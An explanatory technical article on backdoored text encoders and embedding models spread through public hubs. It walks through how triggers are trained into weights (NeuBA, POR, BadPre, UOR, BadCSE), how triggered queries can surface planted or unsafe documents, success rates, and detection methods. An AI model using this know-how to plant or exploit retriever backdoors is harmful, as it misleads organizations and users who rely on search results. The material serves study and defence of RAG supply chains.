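# Backdoored text embedding models spread through public model hubs

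## What a shared embedding model is and what a backdoor in one does

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so search tools can use the vectors to find passages that match a question even when the wording differs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model finds documents this way, and a language model uses them to answer a question. An embedding model in this role is called a retriever.

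Training a good embedding model takes a lot of data and computing, so many organizations download one from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and fetch models. They download a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. In October 2025, it had over 10,000 ready-made models just for Sentence Transformers, a popular Python library for embedding models, according to the library's *SentenceTransformers Documentation*.

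A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model's weights and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word. A backdoored embedding model gives text containing the trigger a misplaced vector. Queries still bring up the documents they should unless they contain the trigger. In that case they bring up other documents, and the person searching may have no way to tell.

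### One checkpoint, from training to answer

E5, a family of embedding models from Microsoft, is a useful example because *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how the models were trained. The mid-sized E5 starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A pretrained language model used as a starting point in this way is called a base encoder. It already produces a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), but those vectors work poorly for search without further training.

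For that training the team collected about 1.3 billion text pairs, far too many for anyone to read, mostly from Reddit and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A pair might be a Reddit post and a comment on it, a Stack Exchange question and an upvoted answer, or the title of a web page and a passage from it. To filter out bad pairs, the team trained a first model on all of them, used it to rank each pair against a million random passages, and kept only the pairs that ranked in the top two. About 270 million pairs remained. The team then used these for contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes other vectors apart. This took about a day on 32 graphics processors for the mid-sized model. A shorter round of training on three labelled datasets completed the model.

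The E5 weights are on Hugging Face, and a developer can load them by writing the model's name in one line of code. Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart* shows similarity scores from a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. For a query asking which planet is known as the Red Planet, a sentence about iron in the soil of Mars scores 0.6115, a sentence about Jupiter 0.4360 and one about photosynthesis 0.1893. The Mars sentence ranks first even though only the Jupiter sentence shares the word "planet" with the query.

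The developer may then train the checkpoint further on the organization's own text pairs, such as support tickets and their solutions. This is clean fine-tuning, provided that no attacker has touched the data. Many users skip this step. Others publish the fine-tuned model as a new checkpoint. For example, the experiments in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) used an E5 model that another group had adapted for AI search agents.

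*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how a system builds and searches the index. The system splits long documents into chunks, because embedding models ignore text beyond a maximum length. The model computes a vector for every token in a chunk and combines them, often by averaging, into one vector for the whole chunk, which a vector database stores. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the database returns the k chunks whose vectors lie closest. The database usually uses an approximate search, because comparing the question with millions of chunks one at a time would take too long. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that scores each returned chunk together with the question and reorders the list. The language model then receives the top few chunks and writes the answer.

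Every step after the first lookup depends on that shortlist. A reranker can lower the rank of a bad chunk, but it can't restore a good one that the retriever left out.

Newer recipes follow the same outline but use different starting models and data. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a large language model instead of BERT. They used another language model to write queries for existing documents, producing about 150 million synthetic pairs, and reused about 12 million of the best in a second round of training. They then merged several checkpoints from that round into one model and released it under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

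### Cosine similarity and the contrastive loss

"Close" here means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $a$ and $b$ with $m$ entries each,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\cdots+a_mb_m}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. If both vectors have length 1, only the sum of products on top remains.

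Contrastive training needs a loss, a number that training drives down. The usual choice is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech and images as well as text. It works like a multiple-choice test: one sample out of N is the true match, and the loss is low when the model gives that sample a high probability. Wang and colleagues write it for text pairs as

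$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,p_i)}}{e^{s(q_i,p_i)}+\sum_j e^{s(q_i,p_{ij}^-)}},\qquad s(q,p)=\frac{\cos(E_q,E_p)}{\tau}$$

Here $n$ is the number of text pairs, $q_i$ is the i-th query and $p_i$ is the passage that belongs with it. Each $p_{ij}^-$ is a "negative", a passage that doesn't belong with the query. $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the vectors the model computes for a query and a passage, $s$ is their score, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The temperature $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right passage. The loss for a pair is 0 when this probability is 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

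E5 uses a temperature of 0.01, so a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, the other 32,767 passages serve as negatives, or wrong answers, for each query, so they don't have to be collected separately. The loss is still standard. Zhang and colleagues use a variant that also pushes queries away from other queries and skips negatives that look like unmarked right answers, and the *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) models went through three rounds of InfoNCE training at a temperature of 0.02.

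The formula puts paired texts side by side regardless of their meaning, so whoever writes the list of pairs decides which texts end up together. An honest developer pairs questions with their answers, but an attacker can use the same formula to put any query that contains a trigger next to a document of the attacker's choice.

### What the attacker adds

The general recipe has two parts, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write as a sum:

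$$\theta_b=\arg\min_\theta\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)+\sum_{(x^*,y^*)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),y^*)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\theta_b$ for the attacker's final backdoored weights, $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's output on a text $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss. $D_c$ is the clean data, where each text has its proper output $y$. $D_p$ is the poisoned data, where $x^*$ is a text with the trigger inserted and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. Minimizing the left-hand sum preserves the model's normal performance, while minimizing the right-hand sum plants the backdoor. Xu, Hua and Xiao use the same form for retrievers, with an extra factor that controls the strength of the attack.

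In a spam filter, $y^*$ would be a label such as "not spam". An embedding model outputs vectors instead of labels, so the attacker picks a target vector. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) defines a trigger as a piece of text that makes the model output the target vector when inserted into another text a set number of times. In the paper's example, a one-line review praising a Harry Potter book gets an ordinary vector, and a sentiment classifier on top of the model labels the review positive. If the same praise is for *Don Quixote*, the trigger, the model outputs a vector of all ones and the classifier labels the review negative. The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier to set this up, which makes the backdoor task-agnostic.

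A trigger can be a rare string of characters, a common word, a topic, or a writing habit, such as a type of grammatical error. A rare string has no effect until someone puts it into a query, whereas a common word or topic turns up in queries from people who have never heard of the attack.

Researchers report two numbers for a backdoored model. Clean performance is how well it does on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to match that of a model without a backdoor because a user's tests will mostly measure this. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's chosen result. Studies define that result differently, and rates based on different definitions can't be compared. For classifiers, Cheng and colleagues describe the share of triggered texts from other classes that are classified as the target class. For a search agent, Xu, Hua and Xiao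 count the questions for which the target document ranks in the top three in at least one round of searching, and separately those for which it does so in every round.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding model had only two dimensions, and an engineer asks a company's search tool how to configure a piece of software safely. The query gets the vector (0.8, 0.6). The right document, the current security guide, sits at (0.6, 0.8). An outdated guide with unsafe settings is still in the collection, at (−0.6, 0.8), and the attacker has chosen it as the target document. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of products:

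- right document: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- target document: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

Now the engineer's question happens to contain the trigger, and the model places it at about (−0.5, 0.87).

| Query | Vector | Score with right document | Score with target document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0 |
| With trigger | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.39 | 0.99 |

The order has reversed, so the language model will get the outdated guide first. Neither document has moved or changed. Someone who checks the collection finds nothing new, and someone who tests the search tool with ordinary questions sees it work.

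InfoNCE alone can produce this move. The attacker lists the triggered query and the outdated guide as a matching pair, with the current guide as the negative. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss on that pair is about 96 when the triggered query is at (0.8, 0.6) and practically zero once training has moved it to (−0.5, 0.87). The clean pairs in the same training run keep the untriggered query where it was.

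An attacker who only wants to hide the right document has an easier job. In one design from *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022), the backdoored model gives triggered text the exact opposite of its clean vector. Here that would be (−0.8, −0.6), which scores −0.96 with the current guide and 0 with the outdated one. The current guide drops to the bottom of the list, and the other documents move up.

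### Three places to put a backdoor

The earliest place to insert a backdoor is the base encoder. An attacker publishes a backdoored BERT-type language model, and someone else builds an embedding model on it without knowing about the backdoor. Shen and colleagues uploaded such a model to Hugging Face and reported it, and they write that the company confirmed the threat. The attacker has the least control here, because the backdoor has to survive contrastive training on what may be hundreds of millions of text pairs.

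An attacker who distributes a finished embedding model faces far fewer obstacles. Chen and colleagues describe a third party who takes a clean model from a trusted provider, improves its embeddings with contrastive training, adds a backdoor in the same training run and shares the result on a hub. Because the embeddings really are better, people have a reason to download the model. In the scenario Xu, Hua and Xiao describe, the victim then uses the backdoored retriever to index its own documents, and the attacker doesn't tamper with any other part of the system.

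The third place an attacker can plant a backdoor is the training pairs, which doesn't require changing the model's weights directly. The attacker posts text where a data collector will pick it up, and an honest team trains the backdoor into its own model. E5's pairs came largely from Reddit and the open web, where anybody can write. Synthetic pairs like those Zhang and colleagues used reduce this risk somewhat, though the documents used for their retrieval pairs still came from the pre-training corpus of the Qwen3 language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes attacks that require control over some of the training data as data poisoning, and distinguishes them from model poisoning, which requires control over the model's parameters.

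### Malware and planted documents

A backdoored model is easy to confuse with a model file that carries malware. Some file formats allow code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. That code can steal passwords or connect to an outside server, and it is separate from what the model computes. A scanner can look for such code, but a backdoor is stored in the model's weights, in a file that may be safe to open. NIST says of AI supply chains in general that scanning model files helps with some of the risks, but finding poisoned weights takes new methods.

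The other attack plants false documents in the collection that the model searches and leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers have studied this attack far more than backdoors. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by the point where the attacker first intervenes. It lists 42 under planted content and 5 under manipulation of the retrieval step, and only 2 of those 5 involve a backdoor in the retriever. The survey files at least one more retriever backdoor under planted content, so 2 is a slight undercount, but the imbalance is large either way.

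A company that searches only its own vetted manuals, or official documentation that outsiders can't edit, is mostly protected against planted documents but not against a backdoored model. The two attacks also work well together, and several retriever backdoors in the literature are designed to retrieve a document that the attacker has planted.

### What an attack on an organization needs

A backdoor can harm a particular organization only if several conditions are met in sequence. Laboratory experiments usually assume some of them. Experiments that measure attack success rate, for example, assume that the victim has installed the model and that the query contains the trigger.

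A backdoored model can do harm only if an organization adopts it. The organization might download the backdoored checkpoint itself, a copy that someone has fine-tuned or converted, or a model that an honest team built on a tampered base encoder or trained on poisoned pairs. The harm therefore depends largely on how many systems use the same few models and how people choose them.

The backdoor then has to survive any further training. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted after users fine-tuned them, but this doesn't show how often that happens with embedding models and the kinds of data that organizations use. If an organization deploys the checkpoint without further training, the backdoor remains in place.

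Somebody also has to use the trigger. If it is a rare string, the attacker needs access to the search box or a way to insert text into other people's queries. Common words avoid this problem (two of the triggers that Xu, Hua and Xiao tested were "author" and "how"), but a buyer's test questions may also contain them and expose the drop in quality.

Finally, the collection must contain a harmful document to retrieve or a useful one to suppress. The attacker may have planted the harmful document, or it may be an old or misleading one that was already there. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), the harmful document is a piece of vulnerable code, and the language model then wrote vulnerable code nearly twice as often. Suppression is easier for the attacker, because almost any collection worth searching already contains useful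 documents.

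## Experiments on general-purpose text encoders

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a base encoder doesn't know what task it will be used for. The victim downloads the encoder, adds a new output layer and fine-tunes the whole model, perhaps for spam filtering or search. Many earlier backdoors for text tied a trigger to a label such as "not spam", which works badly when the task changes. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used six attacks of this kind to plant backdoors using movie reviews, then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. Averaged over six tasks, including the original one, one attack still succeeded 95% of the time, and the other five succeeded at most 55% of the time.

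An attacker can backdoor a text encoder without knowing what task it will be used for. Researchers did this by making the encoder map every triggered text to a target vector chosen in advance. Any model the victim builds on the encoder then receives the same input for all triggered texts, so it gives the same output for each.

### NeuBA and POR: a fixed vector for each trigger

NeuBA, short for neuron-level backdoor attack, dates from January 2021. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, continued the pretraining of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, with one extra exercise added:

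$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{PT}}_{\text{clean}}+\underbrace{\sum_t \mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x\oplus t),\,v_t\big)}_{\text{attack}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{PT}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean text. In the attack term, $x\oplus t$ is a text with trigger $t$ inserted, $f$ gives the output vector for that text, and $v_t$ is the target vector the attacker picked for that trigger. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between corresponding entries of two vectors.

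The attacker needs the published encoder and a collection of ordinary text (here a corpus of books), but no knowledge of the later task. For BERT, the team used six rare symbols as triggers, including ≈ and ⊗, because they expected these to seldom appear in fine-tuning data, so that fine-tuning would leave the backdoor intact. They set the six target vectors far apart to make it more likely that at least one trigger would produce each label.

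The team then fine-tuned the backdoored encoders for three two-label tasks: classifying sentiment in film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), detecting offensive tweets and detecting spam. For each label, the best trigger caused 92% to 100% of texts with the other label to be misclassified. Scores on clean text stayed within 0.4 points of a normal encoder's, so a victim who tested only the finished classifier would not have noticed the backdoor.

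Some runs fell far below the average. The success rate for turning positive reviews negative on BERT averaged 93% over five fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, these figures imply that four runs were nearly perfect and one reached only about two-thirds.

Shen and colleagues published a close relative later that year, called POR for "predefined output representation". The main change is in the clean term. They kept a second copy of the original encoder, whose weights never change, and penalized the backdoored copy for drifting away from it:

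$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T_i')}_{\text{clean text}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq 0}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T_i')+\mathrm{MSE}(T_0,V)}_{\text{text with trigger}}$$

$T_i$ is the backdoored model's vector for token $i$, and $T_i'$ is the original model's. Token 0 is the classification token, which marks the start of every text, and BERT classifiers normally use its vector. When the trigger is present, only this vector moves to the target $V$, while the other tokens' vectors still match the original model's.

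As with NeuBA, the attacker needs the encoder and some text. Shen and colleagues used 280,000 text samples, with 20,000 for each of nine triggers and 100,000 clean ones. Planting such a backdoor takes little computation. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) used the same general approach to poison the smaller version of RoBERTa in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Shen and colleagues tested POR on BERT and five other encoders, using 12 classification datasets and usually 8,000 fine-tuning examples, and reported clean accuracy comparable to that of a normal model. They also compared POR with NeuBA on BERT, inserting one trigger at the start of each text. POR's six triggers succeeded 78.3% of the time on average. The backdoored model that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face averaged 31.0%, although one of its triggers reached 98.7%. This doesn't necessarily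 conflict with NeuBA's original results, because Zhang and colleagues reported the best trigger for each label, while Shen and colleagues averaged over all of them. But an attacker who picks one NeuBA trigger without testing it should expect a success rate closer to 31.0%.

A trigger often has to be inserted more than once to work in a long text. Across five short POR triggers, it took an average of one insertion to flip the predicted label of a sentence from SST-2, where texts average 23 words, and about six to flip that of an email from a spam dataset, where texts average 884 words. If the same holds for search, a trigger should work better in a query than in a long document.

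Two smaller experiments in the POR paper are more directly relevant to embedding models. Embedding models often average the token vectors instead of using the classification token, so Shen and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the average. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, the backdoor's two triggers needed 1.0 and 1.3 insertions. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the classification token, though it was still tested on a sentiment classifier.

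The other experiment located the backdoor inside the model. BERT first looks up a stored vector for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between tokens. Triggered text still got its target vector when the researchers combined a clean lookup table with the backdoored layers, but not when they combined the backdoored table with clean layers. The backdoor is therefore in the layers, which anyone building an embedding model on BERT wants to reuse. The layers also respond to combinations of tokens. BERT splits the trigger "uw" into "u" and "w", and inserting "u" alone had no effect, however often the researchers repeated it.

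### Why the attacker can't choose the label

A classifier on top of an encoder multiplies the text's vector by a set of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and compares the result with a threshold. The weights start out random, and fine-tuning adjusts them until the classifier labels the victim's examples correctly. Those examples provide little information about the region where the attacker has put the target vector, because the encoder never maps normal text there.

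Suppose vectors have two entries, positive reviews sit at (0.9, −0.8) and negative ones at (−0.9, 0.8). The attacker has planted two triggers, with target vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The classifier calls a review positive if its score is above 0. Here are three classifiers that fine-tuning might produce:

| Classifier | Positive review | Negative review | Trigger at (1, 1) | Trigger at (−1, −1) |
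|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: w = (0.8, −0.3), b = 0.1 | 1.06 | −0.86 | 0.6 (positive) | −0.4 (negative) |
| B: w = (0.2, −0.9), b = 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.6 (negative) | 0.8 (positive) |
| C: w = (0.8, −0.3), b = 0.7 | 1.66 | −0.26 | 1.2 (positive) | 0.2 (positive) |

All three label the reviews correctly but assign different labels to the triggers. Every point in the space gets a score, so a target vector always gets some label, but which one depends on how fine-tuning happened to go. In the NeuBA experiments, the same trigger in the same encoder led to different labels when only the random seed for fine-tuning changed.

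Shen and colleagues' remedy is to give the two triggers opposite vectors, as in the example. Reversing a vector flips the sign of its product with the weights, so the two triggers get opposite labels unless the constant is large enough to outweigh that product, as it is in classifier C. For tasks with more labels, they cut the vector into three blocks and fill each block with 1s or −1s, giving eight vectors for eight triggers. On two datasets with four labels each, these triggers reached 90% and 95% of the labels on average. On a dataset with nine labels, they reached 68%, and doubling the number of triggers raised this to 82%.

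The attacker plants several triggers, waits until the victim has deployed the model, and then tries each trigger to see which label it produces. This requires access to the deployed system, and some luck if the attacker wants one particular label out of many. An attacker who only wants wrong answers can use any trigger that produces an incorrect label.

### BadPre: wrong answers in pretraining

BERT's main pretraining exercise is filling in blanks: it sees a sentence with some words masked and has to predict them. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, corrupted this exercise and set no target vector at all. Whenever a sentence contained a trigger, they replaced the right answer with a random word. Written as one objective, the training minimizes

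$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\sum_{(s,w)\in D_c}\ell(F(s),w)}_{\text{clean}}+\underbrace{\sum_{(s\oplus t,\,r)\in D_p}\ell(F(s\oplus t),r)}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $s$ is a sentence with a masked word, $w$ is the right word, $r$ is a random one, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for predicting words. The idea was that a model which has learned to give nonsense for triggered sentences will produce bad vectors for them in any later task. The attacker needs the encoder and text like that used in its original training, in this case English Wikipedia.

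BadPre doesn't target a particular label, so the paper reports how far performance falls instead of an attack success rate. The team fine-tuned BERT for ten language tasks. With a trigger such as "cf" in the text, accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 92.2% to 51.3%, which is close to chance. Accuracy fell almost as far on a task where the model judges whether a passage answers a question. On clean text, most scores dropped by around 1% or less. The largest drop was on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy there fell from 65.7% to 60.7%, which a careful user might have noticed.

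One result suggests that BadPre ends up doing much the same thing as the fixed-vector methods. On a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the score that combines precision and recall fell to zero, so the model didn't correctly identify a single paraphrase. The triggered pairs probably nearly all got the same label, since random errors would have left some paraphrases correctly identified.

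One of the ten tasks was sentence similarity, which looks closer to search. The correlation between the model's scores and human ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.60 when the first sentence contained a trigger. But a BERT model fine-tuned in the standard way for this task takes both sentences together as input and outputs a score, whereas an embedding model computes a vector for each text independently.

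Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the right word with its antonym, which had almost no effect on the later tasks. They suspect this is because a word and its antonym fit into the same sentences, so the model barely had to change to learn the wrong answers.

BadPre's rare triggers make sentences look odd, and a filter called ONION removes words whose deletion makes a sentence read more naturally. Chen and colleagues often evaded it by putting two triggers side by side. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports that BadPre's success rate on SST-2 was 99.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.8% with ONION, and 0.3% with a new defence. The attack therefore carries over into the fine-tuned model, but the victim has reasonable ways to catch it when somebody uses the trigger.

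### UOR: learned vectors, and a harsher test of the older methods

The vectors in NeuBA and POR are guesses about where the labels of an unknown task will lie. Du and colleagues let training choose them. Their method, UOR, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_B=\underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,(z_i^c-z_i^p)^2}_{\text{clean}}\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}}_{\text{attack}}$$

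In the clean term, $z_i^c$ and $z_i^p$ are the vectors that the original and the backdoored encoder produce for the same clean text, and $\lambda$ (set to 1) sets the relative weight of the two terms. The attack term has the same form as InfoNCE. Here a text's "match" $z_p$ is any other text with the same trigger, and clean texts form one more group. Training pulls each group together and pushes the groups apart, so the triggers spread out over the embedding space without anyone choosing their positions.

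A second version, UOR-G, also searches for better trigger words among the 5,000 rarest in the encoder's vocabulary. For BERT, it selected words such as "botswana", "ljubljana" and "telangana", which would be strange in a film review but are normal in a search query. The attacker again knows nothing about the later task, and 30,000 texts were enough for the backdoor training.

Du and colleagues measured success more strictly than Shen and colleagues had. For each label they took the best trigger that landed on it, counted zero if none did, and averaged over the labels. On a two-label task, a score of 50% can therefore mean that the attack works perfectly for one label and not at all for the other. These are their results for BERT after fine-tuning, in percent:

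| Method | SST-2 (2 labels) | AG News (4) | DBpedia (14) | Average of 11 tasks | Clean accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 92.1 |
| NeuBA | 7.0 | 43.0 | 3.7 | 22.8 | 92.1 |
| POR, nine-vector scheme | 50.0 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 92.2 |
| POR, eight-vector scheme | 100.0 | 75.0 | 33.9 | 48.0 | 92.3 |
| UOR | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.9 | 68.8 | 92.9 |
| UOR-G | 100.0 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 92.0 |

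The scheme names come from the original POR experiments. Du and colleagues varied the number of triggers with the task. POR's weakness here is mostly a problem with classifier C. On SST-2, triggers from the first scheme worked 84% of the time but all mapped to the same label.

NeuBA's 7.0% on SST-2 is harder to reconcile with the 93% to 100% in the original paper, since both teams took the best trigger for each label. Part of the gap may come from training effort, because Du and colleagues gave the older methods five passes of backdoor training and their own method fifteen. Researchers who re-run a competitor's attack also have little incentive to tune it. Still, Shen and colleagues tested the model that the NeuBA team had published and also found most of its triggers weak. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies image encoders, lists NeuBA among attacks that depend on restrictive assumptions,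 such as that the later task's data closely resemble the attacker's. These results suggest that NeuBA can work very well, but not reliably.

The row for a model without a backdoor is also needed to interpret the success rates, because ordinary mistakes count as successes. On a hate speech dataset, a clean BERT scored 39% on this measure by misclassifying a lot of text. A success rate of 50% on that task is therefore much weaker evidence of a working backdoor than the same rate on spam, where the clean model scored about 1%.

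UOR-G also worked on two other encoders, averaging 87% on BART and 71% on XLNet. It did much worse outside plain classification. On a multiple-choice task, the backdoored model picked the attacker's option 34% of the time, compared with 7% for a clean model. Du and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem for the attack.

### TransTroj: aiming at a real category

With all the methods so far, the attacker has to wait to see which label a trigger produces. TransTroj, introduced in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), lets the attacker choose the label in advance, but the experiments are on images. The method relies on the observation that dog pictures from the web get vectors in the same region as the dog pictures in a victim's dataset. An attacker who wants the label "dog" can average the vectors of about ten such web pictures and use the result, $r$, as the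 target. When the team plotted NeuBA's predefined vectors, none fell in the dog region.

The attack has two stages. First the attacker leaves the encoder alone and adjusts the trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, until triggered images already get vectors close to $r$. Then the attacker trains the encoder. With signs arranged so that a lower loss means more similar vectors, the objective is

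$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_x\cos\big(\tilde F(x),F(x)\big)}_{\text{clean}}\;\underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\cos\big(\tilde F(x\oplus t),r\big)}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $F$ is the original encoder, $\tilde F$ the backdoored one, and $\lambda$ is 10. Besides the ten reference pictures, the team used 50,000 unlabelled images. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data but does have to guess a category that the victim's task will include.

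Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders for 20 passes on six image classification tasks. The attack's success rate was at least 91% for every encoder and task, and above 99% on every task for ViT, an image model built much like BERT. In their re-run of NeuBA, success rates ranged from 3% to 82%. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within a point of normal, though it fell from 92.8% to 89.3% for ViT on a task of classifying cat and dog breeds. One backdoor aimed at sunflowers succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on three datasets with a sunflower category.

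The second stage carries over easily to text, because a sentence has a vector just as a picture does. The first stage is harder to adapt, because TransTroj can shift every pixel by up to 4% of its range, whereas a word is either in the sentence or not. An attacker would instead need a word search like the one in UOR-G. If the trigger didn't already resemble the target, the text version would lose part of what Wang and colleagues credit for the backdoor's durability. The closest attack for text is BadCSE, from *Apple of Sodom*. It pulls triggered text towards chosen sentences in a finished embedding model.

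### Collapsed vectors are easy to spot

The attack works by giving all triggered texts nearly the same vector, which also makes it detectable. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in BERT. In a clean model, inserting a trigger barely changed a text's vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the versions with and without it, compared with 0.08 in a backdoored model. In the backdoored model, texts about different things that shared a trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 with each other.

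A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for this collapse. Wei and colleagues search for the target vectors by inserting artificial word vectors into clean sentences and adjusting them until the output jumps to an abnormal vector. They correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of which had backdoors. They also found 11 of the 12 backdoors in two models that the NeuBA team had published on Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues object that fine-tuning moves the target vectors, so those found in the original encoder may no longer match those in the victim's model. They instead search for the trigger words, which fine-tuning doesn't change, and report finding at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 encoders.

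Both methods need the model's weights and some clean text, which anyone who downloads a checkpoint has or can easily get. The main obstacle to detecting the classic fixed-vector attacks is therefore that hardly anyone would think to check for them.

### From labels to rankings

These experiments are good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the later task, using few resources and doing little damage to clean performance. They are much weaker evidence about search, because nearly all of them measure success with a classifier. A triggered vector can drift a long way during fine-tuning and still count as a success if it stays on the same side of the classifier's boundary. In the example above, if the target vector (1, 1) drifts to (1, 0.1), classifier A still labels it positive, but its cosine similarity with the original target is only 0.77. In a large document collection,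 many other documents could easily be closer to the drifted vector than the one the attacker intended.

A search system also has no labels for the attacker to target. A triggered query would instead retrieve whichever documents lie near the target vector, and there may be none of interest near a vector filled with 1s and −1s. Hiding documents looks more feasible. If a triggered query kept a similarity of only 0.08 with its normal version, the right documents would probably drop off the shortlist, wherever the query ended up. But that figure comes from an encoder as the attacker released it, before anyone had turned it into an embedding model.

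That last step involves far more training than the fine-tuning in any of these studies. Wei and colleagues found that this type of backdoor fades as the fine-tuning set grows. Of the 13 datasets that Du and colleagues used, 11 have fewer than 130,000 training examples, and the largest, a set of Yelp reviews, has 585,000. The contrastive training that turned BERT into E5 used about 270 million text pairs, more than 400 times the number of examples in the Yelp set.

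## Experiments on finished embedding models and retrievers

When an attacker publishes a finished embedding model and a user deploys it unchanged, the user runs exactly the weights that the attacker tested. The backdoor therefore doesn't have to survive someone else's contrastive training.

### BadCSE: opposite vectors and shared vectors

The first attack of this kind on text was BadCSE, published by Chen, Xin and colleagues in 2022. It turns a clean BERT into an embedding model using SimCSE, a contrastive training method from 2021. The unsupervised version of SimCSE encodes each sentence twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and trains the model to pull the two vectors together. The supervised version uses sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. The team trained on a million Wikipedia sentences for the unsupervised version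 and about 276,000 labelled examples for the supervised one.

To plant the backdoor, they took 10% of the training sentences, made a copy of each, and inserted a rare string such as "cf" or "bb" at a random position. In the untargeted attack, the match for each copy is the vector of the clean sentence with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(F(x\oplus t),\,-F(x))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(F(x\oplus t),\,F(x_j^+))/\tau}}$$

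$F$ is the model being trained, $x\oplus t$ is sentence $x$ with the trigger inserted, and the sum runs over the matches $x_j^+$ of all the sentences in the batch. Training therefore pushes the embedding of a triggered sentence to point in the opposite direction from that of its clean version.

The main test was STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. With a trigger in the first sentence of each pair, a clean supervised model scored 85.66 and the backdoored one scored −82.21. In the unsupervised version, the clean model scored 79.31 and the backdoored one scored −71.01.

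These results are close to the worst possible. Since $\cos(-a,b)=-\cos(a,b)$, a perfect attack would reverse the whole ranking and turn a score of 86 into −86. Random vectors for the triggered sentences would have given a score of around 0.

On sentences without the trigger, the supervised backdoored model scored 86.19, against 86.31 for clean SimCSE. The unsupervised backdoored model lost about two points. Plain BERT's vectors scored only 49.86, so a user who switched from BERT to either backdoored model would have seen a large improvement.

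The targeted attack replaces $-F(x)$ with the vector of one fixed sentence, a line praising a documentary, so that all triggered texts end up near the same point. The paper reports success rates of 91.58% to 98.05%, which are not shares of texts. The team defines the rate as a rank correlation on pairs that all have a human score of 5, but a rank correlation is undefined when every score on one side is the same. Elsewhere they describe it as the similarity between the triggered text and the target sentence, which makes more sense. The 97.34% for the supervised model on STS-B probably means an average cosine similarity of about 0.97.

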